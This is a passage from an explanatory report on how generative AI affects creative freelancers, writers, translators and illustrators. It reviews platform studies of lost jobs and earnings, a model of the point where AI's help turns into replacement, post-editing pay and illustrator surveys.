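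The lay readers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, so their votes are weak evidence of a popular taste for AI prose. The votes do suggest that most lay readers didn't share the experts' objections to it. Lay readers tended to praise passages for being clear and easy to follow, and one complained that an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences, had unbearably long ones.

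The experiment tested a narrow skill. The passages were short, someone else had decided what would happen in them, and the writers were imitating another person's voice. The fine-tuned model had also trained on everything an author had published, while the writers' instructions included twenty extracts. On the other hand, all three models date from 2024, so the poor results with prompting alone are weak evidence of what current models can do.

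A few weeks later, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the writers. Each had received a list of fifteen pairs of passages. A judge had preferred the AI passage to the writer's own in ten of them, and the writer had preferred the AI passage to a colleague's in the other five. The lists left out the pairs in which the writer's own passage had won, so they looked worse than the full results, which may have made the writers' reactions stronger.

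Many were upset. One writer was "pretty horrified" and had thought she could tell AI writing from human writing. Another went back to his own work and asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" A woman who had imitated Roxane Gay, an author she admired, began to doubt her grasp of language. Others looked for an explanation that didn't call their judgement into question. They pointed to the enormous amount of text the models were trained on, or admitted that they had been choosing whatever read most easily. Several decided that the value of writing lay in doing it, which one of them called "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", though this view doesn't protect their income from writing.

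### Whether judgement is what remains

Adobe's account doesn't clearly include producing the work itself. It puts ideas at the beginning, selection and direction in the middle, and cleanup at the end, but an illustrator spends much of her time drawing. In the hypothetical 30-hour book cover project, the finished art took 11 hours, more than any other task. The index and the prose experiment both tested AI on producing finished work, and it did well enough in a large share of cases.

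Adobe also has not shown that the middle of a project has grown. It acknowledges that it has no data on how creatives divide their time, and that it inferred the shift from task-by-task answers and interviews. The idea is plausible, since somebody has to look through forty generated roughs where there used to be four. Finding out whether that adds ten minutes or an hour to the job would require time records from before and after creatives started using AI.

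The remaining judgement may belong to the client. When an agent's work passes in the index, no freelancer has chosen or directed anything between the brief and the delivery. The client wrote the brief and decides whether to accept the result. Publishers already made many of these decisions before generative AI, when art editors and marketing staff chose among an illustrator's roughs.

Even if the illustrator keeps her part of the judgement, that work may fill few paid hours. If AI does the research, the roughs and the finished art for the book cover, she is left with the brief and fee talks, the presentation of roughs and the corrections, which take 7 of the original 30 hours. At her old rate of £16.67 an hour, she would earn about £117 instead of £500. She could charge more per hour for expert direction, but would need more than four times the rate to earn the same from each cover.

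Better evidence supports the narrower claim that AI judges creative work badly. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. After tuning on earlier models, the judge reproduced their overall pass rate, but it passed more of the newer models' projects than human evaluators did: 17.9% against 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.33% for Claude Opus 4.8. It couldn't reliably operate the design software, so it was liable to miss faults such as the malformed model behind the bathroom picture.

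Tests at the research group Epoch AI are less direct evidence because they measure the quality of models' work, not how well models judge it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on the group's own work, including graphic design, by the standards the group applies to staff. The leading models scored 65% on average. The follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for an employee, including the two that top the group's index of AI capabilities.

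Models' judgement is poor, but they already do some of the selecting. The automated judge passed too many projects but ranked the models in nearly the right order, and the critic agent improved the work it reviewed. A freelancer who plans to make a living from selection is relying on the models' judgement staying poor, and developers are trying to improve it.

### Why people still do a task

A person may still do a task because AI can't do it, because the client won't accept AI's version, or because she wants to do it herself. Adobe's low percentages combine all three cases, and each could change for a different reason.

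AI most clearly can't do the physical parts of creative work, such as hanging a light or standing at the back of a church during a wedding. Most of its other limits have been temporary. Typical failures in 2025 included truncated videos and mismatched views of a house. By the following summer, the Center for AI Safety was criticising smaller flaws, such as the prongs on a ring. AI agents' lasting difficulties have had more to do with handling software and checking their own results than with originality, which forecasters had expected to protect creative work.

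Clients can refuse AI-generated work for reasons unrelated to its quality. An art director told Adobe that her team could use AI to mock up an advertisement but could not put AI-generated people in the final version. Another said that her company allowed AI in finished work only if the developer had trained the model ethically and it didn't infringe copyright. The index doesn't reflect such rules, because its evaluators judge the work itself. A generated campaign image could count towards the 41.3% even if a client's ban on AI made it unusable.

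These bans depend on what the client has at stake. Respondents told Adobe they were getting fewer orders for social media posts because some clients now generated their own and settled for adequate results. A ban can also end without AI improving, if a court settles a copyright question or a supplier offers to cover the client's legal costs.

Creative professionals still do some tasks themselves that AI could do. Adobe found that they were reluctant to use it when they cared about authenticity, ownership or emotional effect, or needed to understand a client's feelings. A graphic designer said that the posters she made with AI looked good, but making them felt like cheating. One creative director's team works out its ideas first, then gives the same brief to a model, and starts again if the model produces any of the same ideas.

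That last practice makes a project longer, and somebody has to pay for the extra hours. A salaried team whose client values originality can discard a usable idea. This is much harder for a freelancer on a fixed fee, and some clients now expect a pitch within two or three days. Whether she keeps doing a task herself therefore depends partly on her bargaining position. A survey that measures only how often she uses AI would count a task she gave up under pressure as adoption.

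## Freelance platforms after ChatGPT and image generators

Economists have looked for lost commissions on freelance platforms, websites where clients post jobs and freelancers around the world bid for them. Tests of finished work can't measure these losses, because clients may keep hiring people for work that AI could do, or stop hiring them for work that it does badly. Studies covering 2022 and 2023 agree that writers lost work after ChatGPT's release and that designers lost work after image generators came out. Their headline estimates range from 2% to 24%, mainly because they measured different things.

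Platforms suit this research because most jobs on them are short. Clients decide whether to hire someone each time they have a job, while a publisher may keep a staff designer for years after it could do without her. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, adds that platforms have high turnover and little regulation, so they respond quickly to new technology. Platforms also keep dated records of posts and contracts. Because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, researchers can clearly separate the periods before and after its release.

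Platform data leave out salaried staff, as well as illustrators who get commissions through an agent or from art editors they already know. They also do not cover royalties or repeat licence fees.

### Contracts and earnings on Upwork

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, used work histories from Upwork, one of the largest platforms. In April 2023 they downloaded the profiles of all searchable freelancers and kept about 80,000 who offered services in only one occupation. Few of them can have lived on their Upwork income, since on average they started a new job in 18% of months and earned about $180 a month on the platform. Only 16% were in the United States.

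The affected group was writers, proofreaders and copy-editors, and the comparison group was freelancers in occupations for which ChatGPT seemed less useful. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, by the same researchers for Brookings, gives administrative services, video editing and data entry as examples of these occupations. The researchers used difference-in-differences on monthly records from January 2022 to April 2023, allowing for each freelancer's usual level of work and for changes that affected everyone in a given month.

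After ChatGPT's release, the affected freelancers started 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than the comparison group. Hui and colleagues then repeated the analysis for designers, image editors and artists, counting from April 2022, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2. Their jobs fell by 2.1% and their earnings by 5.2%. Before the releases, both affected groups had followed much the same path as their comparison groups, and both losses grew over the months afterward. The repetition is the study's main strength, because an unrelated cause would have had to affect writers and designers at different times.

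The 2% estimate of the fall in jobs is probably too low. Economists usually measure percentage changes with logarithms, but zero has no logarithm and most of these freelancers had no new job in most months. Hui and colleagues therefore used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which accepts zero and behaves like a logarithm for large numbers. It behaves differently for numbers as small as 0 or 1, so their result of −0.020 doesn't mean a 2% fall. Their own breakdown gives a better idea of the size. The chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which they describe as a drop of about 10%, and those who did find work started 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these amount to a fall in jobs of roughly 11 to 14%, depending on how often writers had worked before.

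The earnings figure has the same problem and is also less reliable. Without the control variables, it shrinks from 5.2% to 3.5% and is no longer statistically significant. The controls include past earnings and client ratings, which ChatGPT's release could itself have changed.

### Whether the best freelancers lost the most

Hui and colleagues found no sign that good freelancers were safer than others, and some evidence that they were less safe. They had expected good freelancers to be safer, as in earlier downturns. The finding became well known through *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. It quotes Hui as saying that for every 1% increase in past earnings, a freelancer lost an additional 0.5% of job opportunities and 1.7% of monthly income.

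The 0.5% and 1.7% are the extra losses in jobs and income for a freelancer who had earned about 2.7 times as much as another, not 1% more. The same error appears in the paper's text, but its table shows that the researchers also applied the inverse hyperbolic sine to past earnings. The 1% reading is impossible because doubling past earnings takes about seventy successive increases of 1%, so a writer who had earned twice as much as a colleague would lose more than her entire income. For a freelancer who had earned twice as much, the extra loss is about 0.35% of jobs and 1.2% of income. Among designers and artists, it is about 0.8% and 2.3%.

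The effect is much smaller than the press release suggests, and barely significant for writers' income. The evidence is stronger for image work. In an August 2023 draft, Hui and colleagues split each group at its median past earnings. Higher-earning designers and artists lost 7% more jobs and 14% more income than lower-earning ones. For writers, the extra losses were 1.2% of jobs and 2.9% of income, and the income figure wasn't significant.

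Part of the pattern may also be arithmetic, because freelancers with steady work had jobs to lose, while a beginner with no jobs before or after ChatGPT counts as having lost nothing. Other measures of quality also give mixed results, and the number of past jobs made no significant difference in either group. The study is better evidence that a good record gave no protection than that top freelancers suffered most.

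Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Their model used each freelancer's profile and hourly rate to predict how many contracts they would win, and the study measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, the contribution of skills, education, experience and reputation fell by 7.8% in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with an unexposed occupation, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. Work also shifted towards cheaper freelancers, and these changes were largest at the end of the period.

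The 7.8% describes how well a profile predicts hiring, not a cut in pay. Siddiq and Zhang used March 2026 data for most profile details and all hourly rates, and they couldn't include freelancers who had closed their accounts by then. Still, their result fits the explanation Hui and colleagues prefer, which is that less experienced freelancers using AI can now produce work close enough to an expert's that clients won't pay extra for the expert.

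Stephany (2026) seems to disagree in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, arguing that freelancers with complex expertise adapt while those with commodified skills face difficulties. Both accounts can be true, because a writer with perfect ratings and ten years' experience of product descriptions has a strong reputation in a commodified skill.

### Job posts for writing, code and images

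Job posts measure client demand more directly. In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023. They compared posts for writing and coding, which they call automation-prone, with posts for jobs that need more manual work. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, automation-prone posts had fallen by 21% relative to the manual ones.

The decline varied widely by type of work. Posts fell by about 30% for writing, about 21% for software, app and web development, and about 10% for engineering. In a February 2024 draft, Demirci and colleagues separately estimated that image generators reduced posts for image creation by 17%. With fewer posts, freelancers also faced more competition for each one.

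Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, divided the work much more finely, sorting more than 3 million posts from an unnamed platform into 116 clusters of similar skills. They used GPT-4o to help label each cluster according to what language models could do in November 2022. They classed 12 clusters as substitutable, meaning that a client with no expertise could get similar quality from a language model alone. Another 59 were complementary, meaning that the job still needed an expert but a language model could at least halve the time it took. The remaining 45 were unaffected, meaning that a model gave only limited help.

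Posts for substitutable skills fell by 24% relative to posts for unaffected skills. This figure is an average over only 12 clusters, so the margin of error is wide, from about 10% to 37%. Much of the gap came from a 17% rise in posts for unaffected skills. If each group had started with 100 posts a week, the unaffected skills would have ended with 117 and the substitutable ones with 24% fewer than that, or about 89. Substitutable posts themselves therefore fell by about 11%, rather than the 7% that Teutloff and colleagues get by subtracting 17 from 24.

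Some kinds of writing suffered far more than others:

| Type of work | Change in posts relative to unaffected skills |
|---|---|
| "About us" pages for websites | −59% |
| Property-related writing | −52% |
| Translation, western European languages | −23% |
| Blog content | −20% |
| Fiction, editing, scripts for explainer videos | No significant fall |
| AI-powered chatbots | +179% |

The researchers advise caution about individual clusters because some were already changing before ChatGPT, and a few of the many estimates will look large by chance. The results at either extreme are more trustworthy than the ranking of those in between.

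The losses in substitutable work were concentrated in jobs of up to three weeks. Clients who wanted experienced writers cut back about as much as those willing to hire novices. In complementary work, the total number of posts didn't change significantly, but posts open to novices fell by about 15%. This is some evidence against the idea that AI mainly helps beginners. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that companies' junior staff can use AI to do work that used to go to novice freelancers.

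Teutloff and colleagues also tested whether the work lost value, and report no significant change in budgets per post. They estimate a fall of about 12%, just short of statistical significance, so the data are compatible with either no change or a fairly serious cut. Budgets are also only what clients say they expect to spend. Applications per post rose by about 22% relative to unaffected skills, almost entirely because there were fewer posts, and this extra competition could push fees down later.

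### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it counted | Comparison | Months after ChatGPT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs started per freelancer | Less affected occupations | 5 | −2% |
| Hui and colleagues | Earnings per freelancer | Less affected occupations | 5 | −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Job posts | Manual-intensive jobs | 8 | −21% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Job posts | Skills that language models barely help with | 9 | −24% |

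Replacing the 2% figure with 11 to 14% closes much of the gap with the 21% figure. Several things could explain the rest. Some clients post a job and hire nobody. If the clients who switched to ChatGPT were often the ones who had been least likely to hire, posts would fall faster than jobs. The effect also grew over time, so a study that stopped in April 2023 would find a smaller effect than one that continued until the summer.

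Posts for substitutable skills fell by 11% from their earlier level and by 24% relative to a comparison group that was growing. Working writers experience the 11% drop, because it means fewer jobs to bid for. The 24% is the better estimate of ChatGPT's effect, provided that posts for writing would otherwise have grown as fast as the comparison group.

### Could something else explain the fall?

Freelance platforms boomed during the pandemic, so a fall in 2023 might just be the end of that boom. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) warns that falling demand for exposed occupations is hard to interpret if economic shocks caused part of it. The comparison groups may not fully correct for this, since a client short of money might well stop ordering blog posts before bookkeeping.

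The platform Teutloff and colleagues studied wasn't in a general slump, since posts for unaffected skills were rising. They also repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on 30 May 2022, using only data from before the real release, and found no effect. That rules out a decline in demand for writing that was already under way, but not one that happened to begin the following winter. The 52% fall in property-related writing, for example, could partly reflect a weak housing market. It's much harder to explain every result this way, because Hui and colleagues found similar losses among designers after image generators were released on a different date.

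AI may also have affected the comparison groups. Hui and colleagues classed data entry as less affected, but language models can do some of that work, and losses there would make the estimated harm to writers too low. The estimate would be too high if clients spent the money they saved on copy on other services in the comparison group, since that would raise demand there. Image generators create a similar problem for Teutloff and colleagues, who counted most graphic design as unaffected because ChatGPT could only produce text. They got almost the same result after removing the graphic design clusters.

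Freelancers also move between fields. Hui and colleagues observed each profile only once, in April 2023, so a copywriter who had already relabelled herself as a marketing consultant would be in the wrong group. They also missed anyone who had closed their account. Counting job posts avoids both problems because it classifies jobs rather than freelancers.

In *Strategic Responses to Technological Change*, Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2024) used freelancers' bids to study these moves. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers bid on fewer jobs and spread their bids differently. In fields where demand fell, they moved into other kinds of work or withdrew from the platform. Where more freelancers were competing, they were more likely to stay in their field but target lower-paying jobs.

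The published version, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, reports a different result on price, with the freelancers most exposed to AI turning towards higher-value contracts. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the earlier version separated falling demand from growing competition, while the later one compares people by their exposure to AI. But the later result suggests that a typical writer is moving upmarket, and the earlier one suggests that they are settling for less. Bids don't show which is happening, since anyone can bid for a better contract without winning it.

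In both versions, highly skilled freelancers were less likely to change fields. They had more to lose, because experience in one kind of writing is worth little in another. This may help explain why a strong record gave so little protection on Upwork.

### What happened after 2023

The early studies measured reactions to the first public versions of these tools. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhu, Tyson and Hui, 2025) extends the record a little with 1.8 million posts from another platform, Freelancer.com. The study appeared online in December 2025, but its data cover only January 2022 to April 2024.

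The researchers identified 16,277 posts after ChatGPT's release that mentioned generative AI, or 1.7% of the total. Such posts rose by 14 a day, from about 15 to 29, while total posts on the platform fell by more than 700 a day, from an average of about 2,600 before the release to 1,900 after it. These figures contradict the researchers' conclusion that new AI work has compensated for the decline in other jobs.

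Zhu and colleagues make the gain in AI-related posts look bigger through a misleading use of difference-in-differences. They estimate that ChatGPT's release added about 750 of these posts a day, which is impossible because there were only 29 a day in total. They used all other posts as the comparison group, and nearly all of the 750 comes from the fall in that group. This method assumes that AI-related posts would otherwise have fallen by the same number, but a category with 15 posts a day could not have lost 700. Comparing percentage changes would have avoided the problem.

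The total fall of about 28% isn't an estimate of AI's effect either. It covers every kind of work on the site, and clients may have had less money or moved to other platforms.

The new AI-related work also offered little to writers. About a quarter of the posts that mentioned ChatGPT asked for written or other content, and these attracted a median of 45 bids each. Posts for building ChatGPT into software attracted a median of 23 and had average budgets about three to four times as high. Hardly any clients seem to have objected to AI. The researchers found only 135 posts that forbade it, though their search would have missed bans phrased in unusual ways.

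Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork. Both companies have a commercial interest in concluding that AI leaves plenty of work for freelancers, but their report shows that posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between the first halves of 2023 and 2025. Over the next year, content writing's share of posts fell by almost a third, from about 1.8% to 1.3%.

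Visual work held up better. Video and animation grew from 8.6% of posts to 10% in the year to mid-2026. Graphic, editorial and presentation design slipped by only 0.14 percentage points, to 10.5%, and art and illustration fell by the same amount. But because Upwork's total number of posts fell between 2023 and 2025, an occupation could keep its share and still offer fewer jobs.

Chin and colleagues also compared 63 types of work and found that those common in ChatGPT conversations tended to lose share on Upwork. The pattern held for 43 types. Of the 20 exceptions, 14 lost share even though people seldom used ChatGPT for them. The figures don't cover other tools, such as Midjourney.

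For writers, the early finding has lasted, and later data suggest that the losses continued to grow, though the original percentages are too old to apply to current tools. Better AI won't necessarily increase losses in every field, because it can raise earnings until it reaches an occupation's inflection point, the level of ability beyond which further progress lowers them. The evidence for illustrators and designers is less clear. Their estimated losses of 2.1% of jobs and 17% of posts date from the image generators of 2022 and 2023, and the Upwork shares since then don't isolate the effect of better generators.

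Freelancers who take on AI-related work may find larger projects but not much higher hourly pay. Chin and colleagues count a post as AI-related if it asks for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output. Fixed budgets for these posts were about 52% higher than for other posts for the same type of work in the same month. Clients offered hourly rates only 1.5% higher, while freelancers hired by the hour worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days, so most of the extra money in hourly contracts paid for extra time.

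## Translators, web developers and the point where help becomes replacement

Writers lost work on freelance platforms after ChatGPT's release, but some other freelancers seem to have gained. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, compared translators with web developers on one platform and found that translators' work and earnings fell while web developers' rose. They argue that both occupations are on the same path from being helped by AI to being replaced by it, and that AI had taken translators further along.

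### The comparison on one platform

The platform, which the researchers don't name, serves clients and freelancers in more than 180 countries. Qiao and colleagues collected the work histories of 7,181 translators, 13,230 web developers and 6,293 construction designers. Construction designers were the comparison group, because ChatGPT seemed to affect their work very little. The researchers kept only freelancers who had accepted a job before November 2022. They then matched translators and web developers with construction designers who had similar experience, prices, ratings and numbers of past jobs.

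The data cover May to October 2022 and January to October 2023. The researchers left out the two months around ChatGPT's release to avoid holiday effects. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that translators accepted 9.0% fewer translation jobs a month and earned 29.7% less from them. Web developers accepted 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more. *AI and Freelancers*, a 2025 conference version of the study, adds a second method that reweights the freelancers instead of matching them. A third method builds a weighted mix of construction designers that tracks the other group before the release. Both give smaller effects in the same direction:

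| Method | Translators' jobs | Translators' earnings | Web developers' jobs | Web developers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | −9.0% | −29.7% | +6.4% | +66.5% |
| Reweighting | −4.0% | −11.6% | +3.6% | +32.7% |
| Weighted mix | −5.4% | −15.5% | +3.9% | +23.1% |

The earnings percentages are less reliable than their direction. As in Hui and colleagues' study, most months brought no new job (about four in five here), and the researchers don't explain how they handled those zeros when converting earnings to logarithms. The usual fix is to add 1 to every figure before taking the logarithm, so a month without work becomes 0 and a month with one averagely priced translation job becomes about 5.8. The 29.7% comes from a fall of 0.353 in translators' average on the logarithmic scale. With the usual fix, roughly the same fall would occur if 6 more months in every 100 passed without a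 job and nothing else changed. For translators who used to find work in 30 months out of 100, that would mean a 20% loss of earnings.

The comparison group, construction designers, raises a bigger doubt. The researchers also studied eleven other kinds of work, and ten of the thirteen gained relative to construction design. Photographers had the largest rise in jobs, at 24%, and by the same calculation their earnings rose by 177%. It is hard to see how a program that wrote text could have caused this. If construction designers had a bad 2023, the other groups would seem to have done better than they really did, and translators would have lost more than the estimate.

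The monthly figures fit this suspicion better for web developers than for translators. Web developers' gain had almost reached its full size by January 2023 and changed little afterwards, which is the pattern a one-off drop among construction designers would produce. The researchers instead attribute it to developers being able to use ChatGPT immediately. Translators' loss of jobs grew from about 7% in January to 12% in October, which looks more like clients gradually learning what the software could do.

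Demirci and colleagues found that job posts for software and web development fell by about 21% on another platform, which also conflicts with the web developers' gain. But the two studies counted different things, and posts can fall while established freelancers each get more work. Qiao and colleagues couldn't check whether this happened, because the platform's limits on data retrieval kept them from counting all the web development jobs. The translators' loss is therefore the firmer result. Translators with more past jobs than the median lost about 14% of their work, while the others lost about 4%, so experience gave no protection here either.

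### A model of help and replacement

Qiao and colleagues explain the two results with a model of Cournot competition, in which each seller decides how much to sell and the total amount on offer sets the price. The sellers are *n* identical freelancers. AI can do a share *a* (from 0 to 1) of the tasks in each job. A job costs a freelancer *c* without AI and (1 − *a*)*c* with it. For most freelancers, this cost is mainly their own time.

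AI also shrinks the market, because some clients start using it instead of hiring anyone. The model calls the size of the market S(a) and sets the price of a job at S(a) − bQ, where Q is the total number of jobs that freelancers do and b is how far each extra job pushes the price down. Each freelancer takes on jobs until another one would add nothing to her profit. When all of them do this, each completes

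q = (S(a) − (1 − a)c) / (b(n + 1))

jobs and makes a profit of

(S(a) − (1 − a)c)² / (b(n + 1)²).

Profit therefore depends on the gap between the size of the market and the cost of a job. Here is an invented example with two freelancers, b = 1 and c = 40:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Market size | Cost per job | Jobs each | Price | Revenue each | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 400 |
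| 37.5% | 95 | 25 | 23.3 | 48.3 | 1,128 | 544 |
| 62.5% | 60 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 450 | 225 |

In the first step, the market shrinks by 5 but the cost falls by 15, so profit rises by more than a third. In the second, the cost falls by another 10 but the market shrinks by 35, and profit drops to little more than half its level before AI. The inflection point is the value of *a* at which a small improvement in AI shrinks the market by exactly as much as it cuts the cost.

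A freelancer whose income rises because AI helps her can't conclude that she is safe. The same progress that raises her profit from 400 to 544 later cuts it to 225, and she couldn't predict the drop from her accounts at 544. On this view, web developers' good year in 2023 is weak evidence of how they will do in later years.

### What the model assumes

The single turning point comes from Qiao and colleagues' assumption that few clients leave at first and that departures speed up as AI improves, because users recommend it to one another, share know-how and get software made for their field. This is plausible, but the opposite could happen in some trades. Suppose that clients with simple texts leave as soon as a usable tool appears, while the rest stay because they need a person to take responsibility for the translation. If the market shrinks from 100 to 70 and then only to 65, while the cost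 falls from 40 to 25 and then 10, profits fall from 400 to 225 and then rise to 336. The researchers advise workers in occupations past the inflection point to look for other careers, but that advice would be wrong for the translators who remained in this market.

The number of freelancers is also fixed in these examples. If the cheaper work at the middle stage of the first example attracts a third freelancer, each earns about 306 instead of 544, less than each earned before AI. Newcomers could therefore cancel the whole gain before AI reached the inflection point.

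Qiao and colleagues tested the model by treating GPT-4's release in March 2023 as a second improvement in AI. The model predicts that no occupation will lose from the first release and gain from the second, and none did. But only three of the thirteen occupations had lost from the first, so the prediction had few chances to fail. The researchers also concluded that four fields, including financial planning and contract law, had passed their inflection points with GPT-4. The evidence for this is thin, since the fall in jobs was weakly significant in two of the four fields and the fall in earnings was not significant in any.

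### Whether an occupation can see the turn coming

Qiao and colleagues concede that the model can't make quantitative predictions, including where an occupation's inflection point lies. A freelancer can measure how many hours AI saves her but not how many clients will leave after the next improvement, because those clients haven't decided yet.

She can watch the number of jobs per freelancer, which starts to fall at the same point as profit. It is a better guide than her fee, since a lower fee doesn't prove that AI has passed the inflection point. In the first example, revenue and price fall in the first step even though profit rises. But the number of jobs shows the turn only after it has happened, and an ordinary recession would look much the same.

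GPT-4 made no measurable difference to web developers' jobs or earnings in 2023. This could mean that AI had reached the point where it stops helping developers and starts replacing them, but it could also mean that few developers had changed how they worked by October. The study's data end that month, so they can't show what happened next.

The researchers placed web developers before the inflection point because they thought ChatGPT could check code, find functions and supply basic modules, but couldn't finish a project. That reason has since weakened, because the coding agents of late 2026 can write, run and correct whole programs. AI is now more likely to have passed web developers' inflection point, but this doesn't establish that their incomes have fallen, since cheaper development may also bring in clients who could never afford a custom website.

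### Correcting machine drafts for less money

Translators have worked with machines for much longer than most creative workers. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, Yilmaz and colleagues found in 2023 that Google Translate had reduced online translators' earnings without significantly changing their prices. More recently, many translators have moved to post-editing, which means correcting a machine-produced draft. Often a translation agency generates the draft and pays a freelancer a lower rate to correct it.

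For *Lost in compensation*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed 176 freelancers in Belgium and 194 in Switzerland between June 2024 and January 2025. Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing. Most also paid less per word for text that matched earlier translations.

At those rates, a translator earns €200 for translating a 2,000-word text and €120 for post-editing it. If translating it takes six hours, she earns about €33 an hour, and she has to correct the machine's draft in 3.6 hours to match that rate. If the draft is poor and she needs five hours, she earns €24 an hour. Because she is paid by the word, she bears the risk of a poor draft, although the agency chose the machine. In the model's terms, AI has cut the cost of the job, but the agency keeps much of the saving.

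In a Belgian survey, 59 of 81 translators thought an hourly rate suited post-editing best, but 63 of the 79 agencies they described paid by the word. Swiss freelancers who post-edited for their own clients usually charged by the hour, at an average of about 94 francs, slightly more than they charged for revising a person's translation. That average comes from only 25 people, and Swiss prices are generally high, but it suggests that the low pay for post-editing comes less from the work itself than from who buys it and how they price it.

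Post-editing is also associated with lower wellbeing. Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues (2025), in *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life*, surveyed 381 members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI) in August and September 2024. Post-editing made up 23.5% of their work on average, though a third did none. Those who did more of it felt that their work made less use of their skills, gave them less control and paid less fairly. When asked whether they enjoyed post-editing, members averaged 2.36 on a scale from 1 to 5.

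These are correlations, so post-editing may not be the cause. Translators who are short of work may accept more post-editing and be unhappy because they lack work. A later ITI (2026) article on translators' working conditions links lower wellbeing to unclear rates and exclusion from decisions about post-editing projects. Agencies could change both without giving up machine translation.

Correcting drafts can also weaken a translator's sense that the text is hers. *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?* (Mao and Zheng, 2026) describes this worry about authorship and professional identity, but notes that translators have responded to AI in quite different ways.

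### Lost work and thoughts of leaving

The best-known figures on translators' losses come from a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators had already lost work to generative AI. About 8% of translators had used it because a publisher or other client asked them to. According to Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation*, the society later added that 43% of translators said AI had reduced their income and 77% expected it to.

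These figures are dated, since respondents were describing the first fourteen months after ChatGPT's release. They are also imprecise. The society had 12,500 members, but The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems* reports only 787 respondents, and only some of them were translators. People who had lost work had more reason to answer. Translators also can't always tell whether a client who has stopped sending work has switched to AI or run out of money.

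Later surveys also show a decline but differ on its scale. Girletti and Lefer report that in 2024 the annual European Language Industry Survey recorded, for the first time, an overall decline in both freelancers' activity and their prices. By 2025, 23% of freelancers in that survey were considering leaving the profession. But in another 2024 European survey, with 600 respondents, about 70% said their rates had risen or held steady, and only 35.5% reported less work.

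Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, report more recent figures, from November and December 2025. Of the 197 translators who answered the question, 29.4% were thinking of leaving because of AI and 17.8% were undecided. Many also said their work had shifted towards post-editing. Nearly half of those who stated their years of experience had worked for more than twenty years, so some may have been close to retirement anyway.

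In Sakamoto and colleagues' survey, 66% of translators intended to stay in the profession for at least five years, and their willingness to do post-editing made no difference to that intention. Of the 212 people who wrote comments, 78 mentioned not having enough work. Lack of work may therefore do more to shrink the profession than dislike of post-editing.

AI may also be reducing the supply of future translators. Of the 48 Quebec respondents who could supervise a student's work placement, 13 were no longer willing to because of AI and another 10 were less willing. Students used to learn on simple, general texts, which clients can now translate by machine.

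### Pay for books and subtitles

Literary translators were badly paid long before AI. The writers' organisation PEN America interviewed 17 translators and 20 editors for its report *Fairness in Publishing* between January 2025 and February 2026. According to Publishers Weekly's *PEN America finds literary translators underpaid, underappreciated*, the report suggests that little has improved since 2023 and that conditions may have become harder. Interviews with 17 translators can't show how much AI has changed book fees, and older problems, such as weak contracts, would have kept fees low even without AI.

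The same caution applies to subtitles and dubbing scripts. Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas surveyed 1,966 audiovisual translators across Europe between June and September 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and found that insecurity was already widespread. Weak demand doesn't seem to be the main problem, since Bowker and Rodrigues note that the 2026 European industry survey found growing business in entertainment, arts and culture.

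Pay can still fall. AI Directory's *AI tools changing translation work, cutting demand for humans*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, describes a subtitler whose agency switched to post-editing and cut her rate from about $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. This is one person's experience, but the cut of about 70% is far deeper than the 40% gap in Belgium. To earn as much in the same hours, she would have to work more than three times as fast and find more than three times as much video to correct.

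## British illustrators' reported losses and American employment figures

Platform records miss much of what happens to illustrators and photographers. Two British trade associations have asked them directly, and about half of those who answered in 2026 said they had lost work to AI. American official statistics showed no clear fall in artists' earnings up to 2024, although film and publishing have lost a great many jobs. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the sources cover different countries, people and years. The remaining conflict is hard to resolve because none of the sources records why a client stopped commissioning work.

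### What illustrators told their association

In its 2026 survey, the Association of Illustrators (AOI) found that 46% of 549 respondents had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* quotes the association as saying that AI is also changing "how commissions are structured, valued and carried out". The table gives the main results from the Beijing News (新京报) article *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026).

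| What illustrators reported | Share |
|---|---|
| AI-generated images in a client's brief or mood board | 62% |
| Lower illustration income over the past 12 months | More than half |
| Work lost because a client chose AI | 46% |
| A request to copy, alter or redraw an AI-generated image | 36% |
| Pressure to accept a lower fee | 31% |
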